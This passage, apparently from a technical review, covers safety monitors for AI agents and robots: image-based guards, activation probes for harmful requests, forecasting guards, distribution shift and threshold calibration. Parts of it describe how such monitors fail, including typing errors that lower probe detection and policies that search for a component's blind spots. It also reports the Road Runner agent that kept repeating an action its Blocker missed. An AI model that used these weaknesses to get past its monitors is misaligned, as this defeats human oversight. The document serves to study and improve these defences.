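Language models also plan tasks for robots, and whether an action is dangerous often depends on the surroundings. Watering a plant is harmless unless there is a power strip underneath it. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that reads an image of the scene and a short description of the next action. It predicts whether the action is risky, which of seven types of risk applies and what the hazard is.

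The training set contains 15,100 pairs made from generated images. Some variants keep the hazard but change the action, so that the robot moves the power strip instead of watering the plant. Others keep the action and remove the hazard. These pairs are meant to teach the guard that neither a power strip nor a watering can is dangerous alone.

The guard has not learned this reliably. The larger of two versions was right on 71.2% of held-out generated scenes but only 54.3% of 329 real photographs, up from 47.3% before training. On a smaller sample of photographs, people scored 85.6% and the guard 50.5%, about what guessing would score if half the scenes were risky. Choi and colleagues point out that models that do well on the generated images also tend to do well on the photographs. That makes the generated images useful for ranking models, but a guard's score on them greatly overstates how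 well it will work in a real home.

Much larger models had trouble too. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4% on the photographs and wrongly flagged 83.3% of the safe scenes. The new guard takes 0.5 to 0.7 seconds per check, which is fast enough for planned steps such as "water the plant". It doesn't apply to continuous motor commands and can't detect a lit stove outside the camera's view.

### Reading activations with a probe

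Running a second language model on every input takes a lot of compute. A *probe* is a small classifier that instead uses the internal activations that the monitored model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Let $x_j$ be the activations at token $j$, where a token is a word or part of a word. A simple linear probe scores a prompt of $n$ tokens by averaging:

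$$f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^\top x_j .$$

The weights $w$ come from training on labelled prompts. Averaging the token scores works on short prompts but fails on very long ones. For example, if a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and comes with 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average is about −1. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of 10 tokens and takes the highest, which would still be 5 here.

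They trained this probe only on short prompts and single or multi-turn conversations, then tested it on inputs that differed from the training data. All the figures in this table are errors, so lower is better:

| Test | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in very long prompts, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful multi-turn conversations, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
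| Known attacks on the model's safeguards, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New automated attacks, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary very long prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The new design largely solved the problem with long prompts, even though its training data contained none. Training another kind of probe directly on long prompts gave a slightly lower weighted error (2.4%) but cost 22 times as much. Looking for the highest score risks false alarms, because a long prompt offers many chances for one. One variant caught every harmful long prompt but also flagged 82% of the ordinary ones.

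The design helped much less with new automated attacks, and the selected probe still missed a quarter of the harmful conversations, even though its training data included such conversations. In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had a lower weighted error than any probe. These results don't support their claim that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested.

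The stronger argument for probes is their running cost, which is less than a ten-thousandth that of the language-model classifiers. In a combined system, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. This system had a lower error than either part alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt. The work has informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

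The main limitation for agents is that these probes classify only the input. A harmless request can still lead to a harmful tool call, for example when the agent pays the wrong person named Zhang Wei. Detecting such a call would require a probe trained on the model's activations while it plans or writes the call, and Kramár and colleagues leave output probes to future work. Even on inputs, small changes such as typing errors can distort a probe's output, as the next section explains.

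### Forecasting with a world model

DreamGuard keeps a running summary of the record to try to catch harm that builds up over time. A frozen language model converts each new piece of text into an embedding, which a small recurrent network uses to update the summary. Before the agent acts, the network predicts the latent state that would follow. Separate outputs estimate whether the action is immediately hazardous and whether the record is heading towards a hazard.

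The second output learns from labels that rise as the hazard approaches. If the first hazardous step is $t^*$, an earlier step $t$ within a fixed range gets the label

$$y_t=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^*-t-1}{\rho}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ sets how quickly the label fades. With $\rho=2$, the last step before the hazard has a label of 1 and the one before that has 0.61. If the agent in the earlier example found the file, moved it and shared it in three consecutive steps, moving it would have the same label as sharing it. As with the FASP labels for robots, the label depends on what the recorded agent did next. In another record, the agent might move the same file and never share it.

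The designs differ in what they need to read and when they can act:

| Design | What it reads | When it can act | Reported cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model that reads text | Request, history, tool descriptions and planned call | Before each call | 1.36 seconds (TS-Guard) |
| Probe | Activations that the monitored model has already computed | After the model processes the prompt | Under 1/10,000 of a language-model check |
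| World model | Request, latest observation, planned action and running summary | Before each call, possibly several steps before the harm | 0.025 seconds (DreamGuard) |

The times were measured in different studies on different hardware, but Lin and colleagues also timed AgentDoG 1.5 in their own tests, where it took about 40 times as long as DreamGuard. A guard that reads text must process a record that grows with every step, while DreamGuard's summary stays the same size.

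Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on a single dataset, SafetyDrift, in which risk accumulates over several steps. In the held-out part of SafetyDrift, it caught 96.3% of unsafe records, with 3.7% false alarms, and intervened before the first hazardous action in the same percentage of unsafe records. These percentages correspond to 26 out of 27 and 1 out of 27, so the test probably contained only a few dozen records. In the comparison of early warnings, several other guards' percentages fit a total of 31 records instead, so the guards may not all have been tested on the same records.

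The other three datasets test DreamGuard under distribution shift. It caught 74% to 77% of unsafe records, but its false alarms rose to 9.8% on ASSE-Security, 13.6% on ASB and 29.4% on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, AgentDoG 1.5 caught almost the same share with 19.6% false alarms. DreamGuard caught about twice as many unsafe records as AgentDoG 1.5 on ASSE-Security and three times as many on ASB, but with far more false alarms. It may therefore have caught more partly because it raises alarms more readily.

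The best evidence for forecasting is a test on ASSE-Security in which the researchers removed the guard's prediction of the next state. The guard still caught 76.1% of unsafe records, down from 77.2%, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. On this dataset, forecasting mainly helped the guard to recognise safe actions.

### Do forecasts make agents safer?

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts from general language models. The forecasting model described an action's likely consequences and any later risks. Some agents had no forecasts, some could ask for forecasts and were free to ignore them, and some had to submit each eligible action to a check that returned risky actions for revision.

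The researchers ran four agents on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office tasks, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. Each cell gives the results with no forecasts, optional forecasts and compulsory checks, in that order:

| Agent | HarnessAudit safety score | HarnessAudit task completion | IS-Bench tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 | 23.0%, 24.2%, 22.4% |
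| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 | 20.4%, 20.0%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 | 28.3%, 28.9%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 | 27.5%, 22.0%, 26.0% |

Optional forecasts made little consistent difference. On the office tasks, agents that consulted a forecast usually changed their action, but the change seldom made it safer. Compulsory checks raised the safety scores of all four agents on the office tasks, by 3 to 10 points, but only Gemini's on the household tasks. With these checks, agents used 6.3 times as many tokens as they did without forecasts on the office tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

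Zhao and colleagues found two weaknesses in the forecasting models that help to explain this. The models could miss many of the risky cases even when their overall accuracy was good, and their safety forecasts were much worse further ahead. The safety gains could also persist when the researchers deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so some of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider, regardless of the forecast. A later section covers what an agent should do after a guard flags a risk.

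These findings conflict with DreamGuard's less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues used general models that write their forecasts as text, following an earlier system called SafePred. Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred and found it caught only 37.0% of unsafe SafetyDrift records while flagging 44.4% of safe ones. Both studies give reasons to doubt such forecasts. Neither shows whether a small model trained specifically on risk labels would have helped the agents in HarnessAudit.

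The studies also measured different things. Most of DreamGuard's results measure how well it classifies recorded runs, while Zhao and colleagues measured what live agents did. Lin and colleagues ran one live test, with GPT-5.1 as the agent, and reported a safety rate of 72.9% with 90.4% of useful work preserved. This was the best trade-off among the guards they compared, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting.

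The studies disagree most clearly about early warning. DreamGuard's figure of 96.3% suggests that a guard can predict harm several steps ahead, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that forecasts become less accurate further ahead. But DreamGuard predicts only the next latent state and then estimates whether a hazard is near, which is easier than describing a distant event. The 96.3% figure also comes from a small test on the dataset DreamGuard was trained on. On ASSE-Security, it intervened before the first hazardous action in only 34.8% of unsafe records. A more direct test would be to corrupt DreamGuard's predicted states while it guards a live agent. If the agent stayed just as safe, its safety could not be due to the forecasts.

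## How the estimates go wrong when conditions change

DreamGuard's false alarm rate was about eight times as high on AgentDojo as on held-out data from its own training source. The guard was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the data. A component's error rate depends on the mix of situations it is tested on, and deployment changes that mix.

### Reweighting the errors

Divide the situations an agent can meet into kinds, and let $m(x)$ be the share of unsafe actions that the component misses in situations of kind $x$. Let $p_{\text{log}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the shares of all unsafe actions that belong to that kind in the log and in deployment. The miss rate in deployment is

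$$M_{\text{new}}=\sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\,m(x)=\sum_x p_{\text{log}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{log}}(x)}\,m(x).$$

This is the miss rate on the log, with each kind of situation reweighted by how often it occurs in deployment relative to the log.

Suppose a hospital robot's safety component misses 0.5% of unsafe actions in familiar states and 30% in rare ones, such as a crowded lift. If 2% of the unsafe actions in the log come from rare states, the miss rate on the log is $0.98\times0.5\%+0.02\times30\%\approx1.1\%$. If 40% of unsafe actions in a busier hospital come from those states, the miss rate there is $0.6\times0.5\%+0.4\times30\%=12.3\%$. The miss rate is about eleven times as high even though the component is no worse in any state.

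If no kind of situation becomes more than $k$ times as common as in the log, the deployed miss rate is at most $k$ times the logged one. Here $k$ is 20, so the limit is about 22%. But if a situation that arises in deployment never occurs in the log, $p_{\text{log}}(x)$ is zero, so no finite $k$ exists and the log sets no limit on the errors there. The SQRL theorem avoids this problem only by assuming full coverage.

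Engineers can use the formula to estimate a miss rate before release if they know roughly how often each kind of situation will occur. The estimate will be imprecise because it depends heavily on the rarest records. With 1,000 unsafe actions in the test set, only 20 come from rare states, so the 12.3% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Reweighting whole runs is harder still, because the ratios for all the steps multiply. If the new policy would take each of 50 logged actions with probability 0.6, and the old one took each with probability 0.5, the run gets a weight of $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, notes that estimates of this kind vary too much to be effective.

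### Five causes

The calculation above also assumes that $m(x)$ stays the same. That is reasonable if the agent only meets new states or takes new actions, but not if the same action now has a different result or if people now count it as harmful. It helps to keep the causes apart because they call for different repairs:

| Cause | Example | What the engineers would see |
|---|---|---|
| New states | The hospital opens a ward with glass doors | Errors cluster in the new ward |
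| New actions | A new policy takes corners faster than the old one | Errors begin with the policy update, in places the log covers well |
| Changed dynamics | A polished floor lengthens the braking distance | The robot stops further along than the model predicts |
| Changed meaning of failure | The hospital bans robots from a corridor during emergencies | Predictions of movement stay accurate, but staff object to actions that the component passes |
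| Search for the component's errors | The policy learns which approach to a doorway gets a low risk score | Estimated risk falls while collisions rise |

Several causes can occur together, since new actions usually lead to new states. Shao describes how small mistakes compound in policies that imitate an expert. A mistake takes the agent to a state the expert never visited, and its training didn't teach it how to get back. A safety filter can start the same process by replacing actions, because the robot then visits states that its policy would not have reached alone.

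A log can also become misleading under a new policy, even if the policy stays within the log's coverage. Shao gives the example of airline records in which prices and ticket sales both rise during the holidays. A learner that doesn't know about the holidays may conclude that higher prices increase sales. The holiday season is a *hidden confounder*, something that affects both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data.

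A safety critic can make the same mistake. Suppose the old robot's operators slowed it down whenever they saw a spill, but the log doesn't record spills. Slow driving then comes before many of the slips in the log, so the critic rates it as dangerous. The critic will then raise false alarms when a new policy slows down for other reasons. More logs from the same operators would only reinforce this error.

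A change in what counts as failure can make an estimate badly wrong, even if the robot and the building stay the same. Suppose a component misses 1 of 100 unsafe actions, and the hospital then bans a kind of action that the component always passes and that occurs 50 times in the same period. The component now misses 51 of 150 unsafe actions, so its miss rate rises from 1% to 34%. This is often the easiest kind of change to correct for, because people can relabel the old records under the new rule. After a change in dynamics, relabeling isn't enough, because the recorded outcomes no longer show what would happen.

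### Small changes to a probe's input

A component can face a new input even when the agent's situation is almost the same. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested this with typing errors. The researchers trained a linear probe on 168,440 messages from 29 datasets to detect malicious requests, including prompt injections. The probe read the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test message, mostly near the end, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark.

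At a false alarm rate of 1%, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many malicious messages. Moving the threshold couldn't fix this, because the scores of malicious messages had moved into the range of harmless ones. To detect 96.7% of the edited messages, the probe had to flag 5% of harmless ones. The edits mostly didn't change how the language models interpreted the text. In a check on three models, which also included much heavier typing errors, a language-model judge rated the model's interpretation of the request as unchanged in 94.6% of cases.

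The damage depended on which tokens the probe read. A typing error rotated the activations at the altered token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of this effect remained about ten tokens later. A larger classifier that read the same last token as the linear probe lost 12.5 points, which was no better. Probes that read the whole message lost at most 0.5 points.

Reading the whole message helped less when the researchers put an error in every second word. Probes that used attention or picked out the highest scores, like those in the Gemini study, lost about 4 points. The single-token probe lost 7, and a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 17.

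David and colleagues tried two remedies for the single-token probe. Training it on messages with typing errors raised detection of the edited messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. Adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activations at the end of that text raised detection to 98.7%. The second remedy doesn't require engineers to guess which errors users will make.

Typing errors were a fairly mild test compared with new datasets. When probes were tested on a dataset left out of training, their accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, even with no typing errors added. The new datasets contained different requests and attacks, and giving the probes more of each message did not make up for the lack of training on them. The probe results come from one language model, and the mix of typing errors wasn't based on measurements of real users.

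Numerical variation did much less harm. The number of requests a server processes together and the number format it uses both slightly change how it rounds its sums. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three language models under one setting and tested them under others, with batches of 4, 8 or 16 requests and three number formats.

For probes that read the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 points across 1,392 comparisons, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. The size of the disturbance helps explain the contrast with typing errors. Changing the batch size in a common low-precision format moved the activations by about 1% of their length, while a rotation of 43 degrees moves them by about 73%.

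Verdicts changed more often when the probe read text as the model generated it. Rounding sometimes made the model choose a different word, and the rest of the text then diverged. By the twentieth token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between two runs. Almost all of these differences came from the changed text rather than from rounding's direct effect on the probe, since 12.9% of verdicts differed where the text had diverged and only 0.15% where it hadn't.

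At the twentieth token, overall accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average because almost as many verdicts changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. For a guard that blocks payments, a change in 2.8% of verdicts is a real problem even if accuracy stays the same. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam. He expects safety probes to be more sensitive to changed conditions because they have to work at low false alarm rates on harder cases.

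### New actions and changed dynamics can favour different critics

The best critic design depends on the kind of shift it will face. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) compared two designs on a simulated four-legged robot. Both critics estimate whether the robot will stay upright over a short period. The *state-only* critic scores a state, so the filter first uses a standard physics model to predict the state an action will lead to. The *state-action* critic scores the action directly and needs no physics model when it runs.

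The researchers trained the critics alongside the walking policy, on flat ground with randomised physical settings, then tested them with stronger pushes, uneven ground and random disturbances to the robot's actions. Under pushes and on new terrain, the state-action critic kept the robot upright more often than the state-only critic did. The state-only critic scored the wrong next state because the physics model no longer matched what happened to the robot. In one run, it predicted a sharp drop in safety when the robot was in little danger, and the filter made needless corrections.

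Frequent action noise reversed the result. The state-action critic takes the action as an input, so unusual actions directly disrupt its estimates. The state-only critic receives only their predicted effect, and that prediction is reliable as long as the physics hasn't changed. Ju and colleagues report these results as curves averaged over five training runs, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

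Under pushes, the state-action critic missed 8.0% of failures on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground, so its miss rate more than doubled on the new terrain. These figures are hard to reconcile with the critic's reported accuracy of 62% and 58%, because the miss and false alarm rates imply a much higher accuracy. The increase is therefore more credible than the exact percentages.

### Safety learned on one patient

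Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied changed dynamics in a diabetes simulator. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. People vary in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb it, so the same dose affects them differently. The agent can't observe these traits directly.

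The researchers trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO). They trained a separate policy for each combination of three age groups and three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others without retraining.

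They then added a *shield*, a run-time filter that forecasts each patient's glucose for up to two hours. The forecasting model combines several learned glucose curves, with weights fitted to the patient's recent data. The shield makes the policy less likely to choose a dose or meal if the forecast glucose goes outside a safe range.

The first two columns of figures show the percentage of time in the target range without the shield. The others show how many points the shield added on unseen patients:

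| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
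| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven algorithms met the target of keeping glucose in range 80% of the time on the training patient, but none met it on the unseen patients. With CPO, the time outside the range rose from about 3 hours a day to 5.6. PCPO did not get worse, but only because it had never learned to control glucose. The tests ran for seven simulated days, whereas training used one-day episodes, so the new patients may not account for the whole decline.

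The shield recovered a useful part of the loss, although the paper's headline gains of 13–14% come from two algorithms in one condition. Across all eight algorithms, the average gain was 4.5 points for type 1 diabetes, 7.8 for type 2 with a pump and 4.4 for type 2 without one. Without a pump, the shield also made glucose levels swing more widely under three of the algorithms. It helped PCPO very little because it can only adjust the choices the policy produces.

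Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast is too high by more than a set margin with probability at most $\alpha$, an action the shield permits will keep glucose above the lower limit with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This condition replaces an assumption about the policy with one about the forecast. Recent data can show that a patient responds weakly to insulin but not that the patient forgot to report a meal, and the researchers list such events as a limitation.

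### A policy that searches for errors

The other causes change the situation without regard to the component's weaknesses. A policy in search of reward can move straight towards them. If each unsafe attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%.$$

Even when the miss rate for a single action is low, an agent that keeps trying can therefore have a high chance of getting an action past the component. Real attempts are rarely independent. A fixed component gives the same answer each time the agent proposes the same action in the same state, so repeating a blocked action doesn't help. But once a varied attempt succeeds, the agent can repeat it, and its later attempts will pass far more often than 1% of the time. The Road Runner agent of Saunders and colleagues did this after it found a place where it could die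 without the Blocker stopping it.

Even before deployment, a policy trained on a fixed log can favour untried actions whose danger the critic underestimates. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that the policy can also overestimate the rewards of untried actions, which makes it even more likely to choose them.

Good average accuracy does little to prevent bad selections, because selection depends on the most extreme estimates. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports that learned models ranked whole recorded runs reliably, but when training was repeated with different random seeds, the top 1% of choices overlapped by as little as 39% on one task. A policy that gives most weight to the highest-rated examples therefore depends on the least stable part of the ranking.

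Even stable rankings didn't guarantee a safe policy. In a simulated swimming task, the model was 99.6% accurate on held-out runs and its top choices overlapped by 90%, yet the resulting policy had a cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20. In another task, the policy stayed within its limit even though the model had the lowest accuracy of all, 79.8%.

### What uncertainty and novelty can miss

An obvious remedy is to have the component report when it is unsure. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a robot safety critic that estimates both the risk of an action and the uncertainty of that estimate. If either is too high, a recovery policy takes over. The uncertainty is

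$$\sigma^2=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)},$$

where the network itself produces $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\nu$, and a larger $\nu$ stands for more evidence. This takes one pass through one network, so it is faster than comparing several networks.

In two simulated tasks and one real task, plugging in a USB connector, Shithil and Liu's system had 13.4–57.1% fewer unsafe events than an earlier method with a recovery policy. They do not claim that it guarantees zero violations. The training loss penalises the critic for assigning strong evidence to a wrong prediction, but only for recorded actions. For an action unlike any in the records, the amount of evidence is an unchecked estimate from the same network that made the prediction.

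Other methods have the same weakness. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes inputs that networks classify confidently even though they lie far from the training data. The networks in UNISafe can likewise all make the same wrong prediction.

Engineers also disagree about what a filter should do when its critic's estimate is uncertain. Shithil and Liu's system intervenes, while the filter of Ju and colleagues makes a smaller correction, which makes sense if the critic may be wrong about which direction is safe. Intervening is safer only if the recovery policy works in the unfamiliar situation.

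A detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't rely on the component's own confidence, but the component can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Suppose a detector receives equal numbers of both and flags exactly the brightened ones. About 80% of its alarms would be false, because the classifier was right about those images. The detector would also miss every mistake on the ordinary images, about a quarter of all the mistakes.

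Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on 27 sets of altered or unfamiliar images. They found that excellent scores for spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety and didn't identify the detector that caught errors best. They therefore recommend judging a detector by whether it rejects wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes the same approach and points out that a classifier usually gets some examples wrong even in its training data.

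*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) redefines an unfamiliar input as one for which engineers can't rely on the model's predictions and uncertainty estimates. This is closer to what a safety team needs to know. But testing a detector against either definition requires examples with known answers, and nobody has those for a hazard that hasn't yet occurred.

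Some changes don't show up in the input. If a wet road looks dry, engineers can find the error by comparing the predicted stopping distance with the real one, but only after the car has braked. If the hospital changes its rules about where the robot may go, the sensor readings stay the same, and the component will keep applying the old rules until someone updates it.

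## Choosing the threshold and bounding the miss rate

A safety component's threshold can matter as much as its training. Changing the threshold made a large difference in tests of both UNISafe and SQRL. Engineers can treat the component's score as a probability of failure and choose a threshold by weighing how bad each kind of error would be. They can also set the threshold from the scores of known failures, which doesn't require interpreting the scores.

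### Checking what a score means

If a score is calibrated, about one in ten of the actions that score 0.1 end in failure, but a trained network's scores often don't match the real failure rates. One common reason is that engineers raise the share of harmful actions in the training data, or give them extra weight, because they are rare. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) did both in *CORA* when they trained a guard for agents that operate a phone. These changes help a guard recognise harm, but they also push its scores up.

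If the scores were accurate for the training mix, engineers can correct them with

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})},$$

where $s$ is the score, $p$ is the corrected risk, and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ and $\pi$ are the shares of unsafe actions in training and deployment. Suppose half the training examples were unsafe, but only 100 in a million deployed actions are. A score of 0.9 then means a risk of about 0.09%.

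Other errors have no such formula, so engineers have to measure them on held-back episodes. They group actions with similar scores and count the failures in each group. If 2,000 actions score close to 0.1 and 300 of them end in failure, the true risk at that score is about 15%. Very low scores are hard to check this way. A group of 1,000 actions with a true risk of 0.1% contains one failure on average, which is too few to distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%.

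*Temperature scaling* corrects scores by dividing the network's raw output by a fitted number before converting it to a probability. This moves all scores toward or away from 0.5 but leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't undo the upward push from extra harmful examples. *Isotonic regression* replaces each score with a failure rate estimated from the held-back data, never giving a higher score a lower rate. It can correct more kinds of error but needs more data. Neither method can move a risky action above a safe one that scored higher, so neither makes the component better at telling them apart.

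Language models add a further difficulty when they give only coarse scores, a problem *ConformalGuard* (2026) examines in its tests of phishing detectors. If a guard answers in tenths, for example, engineers can't use a threshold to separate the actions it scores at 0.9 from one another. *ProbGuard* (2026) instead builds calibration into training. It samples continuations of a language model's partial answer and trains the guard to predict the share that are unsafe.

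### Why most alarms can be false

An assistant takes a million actions a day, of which 100 are unsafe. Its guard catches 95% of the unsafe actions and flags 0.5% of the safe ones. Each day it misses 5 unsafe actions, catches 95 and raises about 5,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95+5{,}000}\approx1.9\%.$$

If a person spends 30 seconds on each alarm, checking them all takes about 42 hours of work a day. For half the alarms to be right, the guard could flag only about one safe action in 10,500.

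This problem does not show up on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions, where 99.5% of the same guard's alarms would be correct.

Comparisons between guards can also mislead when the test sets have different mixes of safe and unsafe records. On MobileRisk, a benchmark for phone agents, Feng and colleagues report that 58.6% of their guard's alarms were correct, compared with 14.3% for a general vision-language model. The percentages for their guard fit a set of 204 records, half of them unsafe, while those for the general model fit 130 records, only 7 of them unsafe. Their guard caught 76.5% of unsafe records and flagged 53.9% of safe ones. At those rates, only about 7.5% of its alarms would be correct on the general model's mix, so its reported lead in precision seems to come from the difference in mix.

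### Weighing misses against interruptions

Let $M$ be the cost of letting an unsafe action through and $I$ the cost of interrupting a safe one. If an action is unsafe with probability $p$, letting it through costs $pM$ on average and stopping it costs $(1-p)I$. Stopping it is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{I}{I+M}.$$

If an interruption costs $2 of someone's time and a miss costs $1,000, the threshold is about 0.2%. In the example above, 5,000 false alarms cost $10,000 a day and the 95 catches save $95,000, so the guard is worth running even though 98% of its alarms are false. If a miss cost only $50, the catches would save $4,750 and the guard would cost more than it saved. The team should then raise the threshold to about 4%.

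This calculation needs a calibrated probability, and it leaves out how people react to alarms. Someone who sees more than 50 false alarms for every real one may start approving actions without reading them. The harm from a miss is also hard to quantify when it is an injury or a leaked medical record.

Teams can instead set the miss rate they will tolerate and then minimize false alarms. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to guards for tool-using agents. For a given miss rate, the rule with the fewest false alarms ranks actions by how much more likely the evidence is if the action is unsafe than if it is safe. No combination of guards using the same information can do better, so once a guard follows this rule, a team can reduce misses without adding false alarms only by giving the guard better information.

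### Small risks over many steps

Small risks add up over a long task just as they do over repeated attempts to get past a component. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%.$$

False alarms add up in the same way. At 0.5% per step, about 99% of safe 1,000-step episodes would contain at least one.

Real steps are rarely independent. If failures cluster in a few bad episodes, the same average risk per step can leave most episodes without a failure. Dividing the episode's limit by the number of steps gives a per-step limit that is safe for any pattern of failures, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the chances at each step. Ray uses this rule, called the union bound. Under it, keeping the risk for a 1,000-step episode below 5% means keeping each step's risk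 below 0.005%, and a team would need a huge amount of data to show that it had. By comparison, *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses 1,000 trials to bound how often an agent selects the wrong tool in a single step.

Calibrating on whole episodes, with one score for each, usually takes less data. The right score depends on what happens after an alarm. If the first alarm ends the run, engineers should use the highest score before the failure, since one timely alarm is enough. If the filter replaces an action and the run continues, they should use the lowest score among the unsafe actions, since the filter has to catch them all. Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds from the highest score in each safe run. This limits the share of safe runs that the guard interrupts, but doesn't limit its misses.

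### A threshold from 99 known failures

*Conformal calibration* turns a set of known failures into a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. For a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Freeze the component, then collect 99 unsafe cases that played no part in its training, each from a separate episode.
2. Score the cases and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the limit by one more than the number of cases, which gives $0.05\times100=5$.
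4. Flag every action that scores at or above the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores.

The component then misses a new unsafe case from the same source with probability at most 5%. When the new case is ranked by score with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, because all the cases come from the same source. The component misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five.

With $n$ unsafe cases and a miss-rate limit of $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$. Since $k$ must be at least 1, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe cases, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

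The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or useless. A component that scores at random can meet the 5% limit on the miss rate by flagging about 95% of all actions. Ray notes that meeting the guarantee can even mean blocking everything.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested the method on a robot arm that tipped an opaque bottle, which was either empty or filled with rice. A world model predicted the risk of a spill using either a camera alone or a camera and a touch sensor. The camera-only version predicted a risk below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill.

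They collected 50 spills and set a 12% limit on the miss rate, so the threshold was the sixth-lowest score. It was 0.02 for the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. In 50 new trials with a filled bottle, the robot spilled rice 14% of the time with either version, which is consistent with the limit, although the 95% interval runs from 6% to 27%. With an empty bottle, where tipping is harmless, the camera-only filter allowed the movement in 18% of trials and the filter with touch in 60%. After calibration, the two filters had the same spill rate, but the camera-only filter, which had less information, stopped many more safe movements.

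Stricter limits also cost more. In the maze study by Mootz and colleagues, the threshold came from 598 hazards, each from a different episode. This table shows how many safe actions two of their filters refused at different limits:

| Limit on missed hazards | Refused, classifier on the finished world model | Refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
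| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

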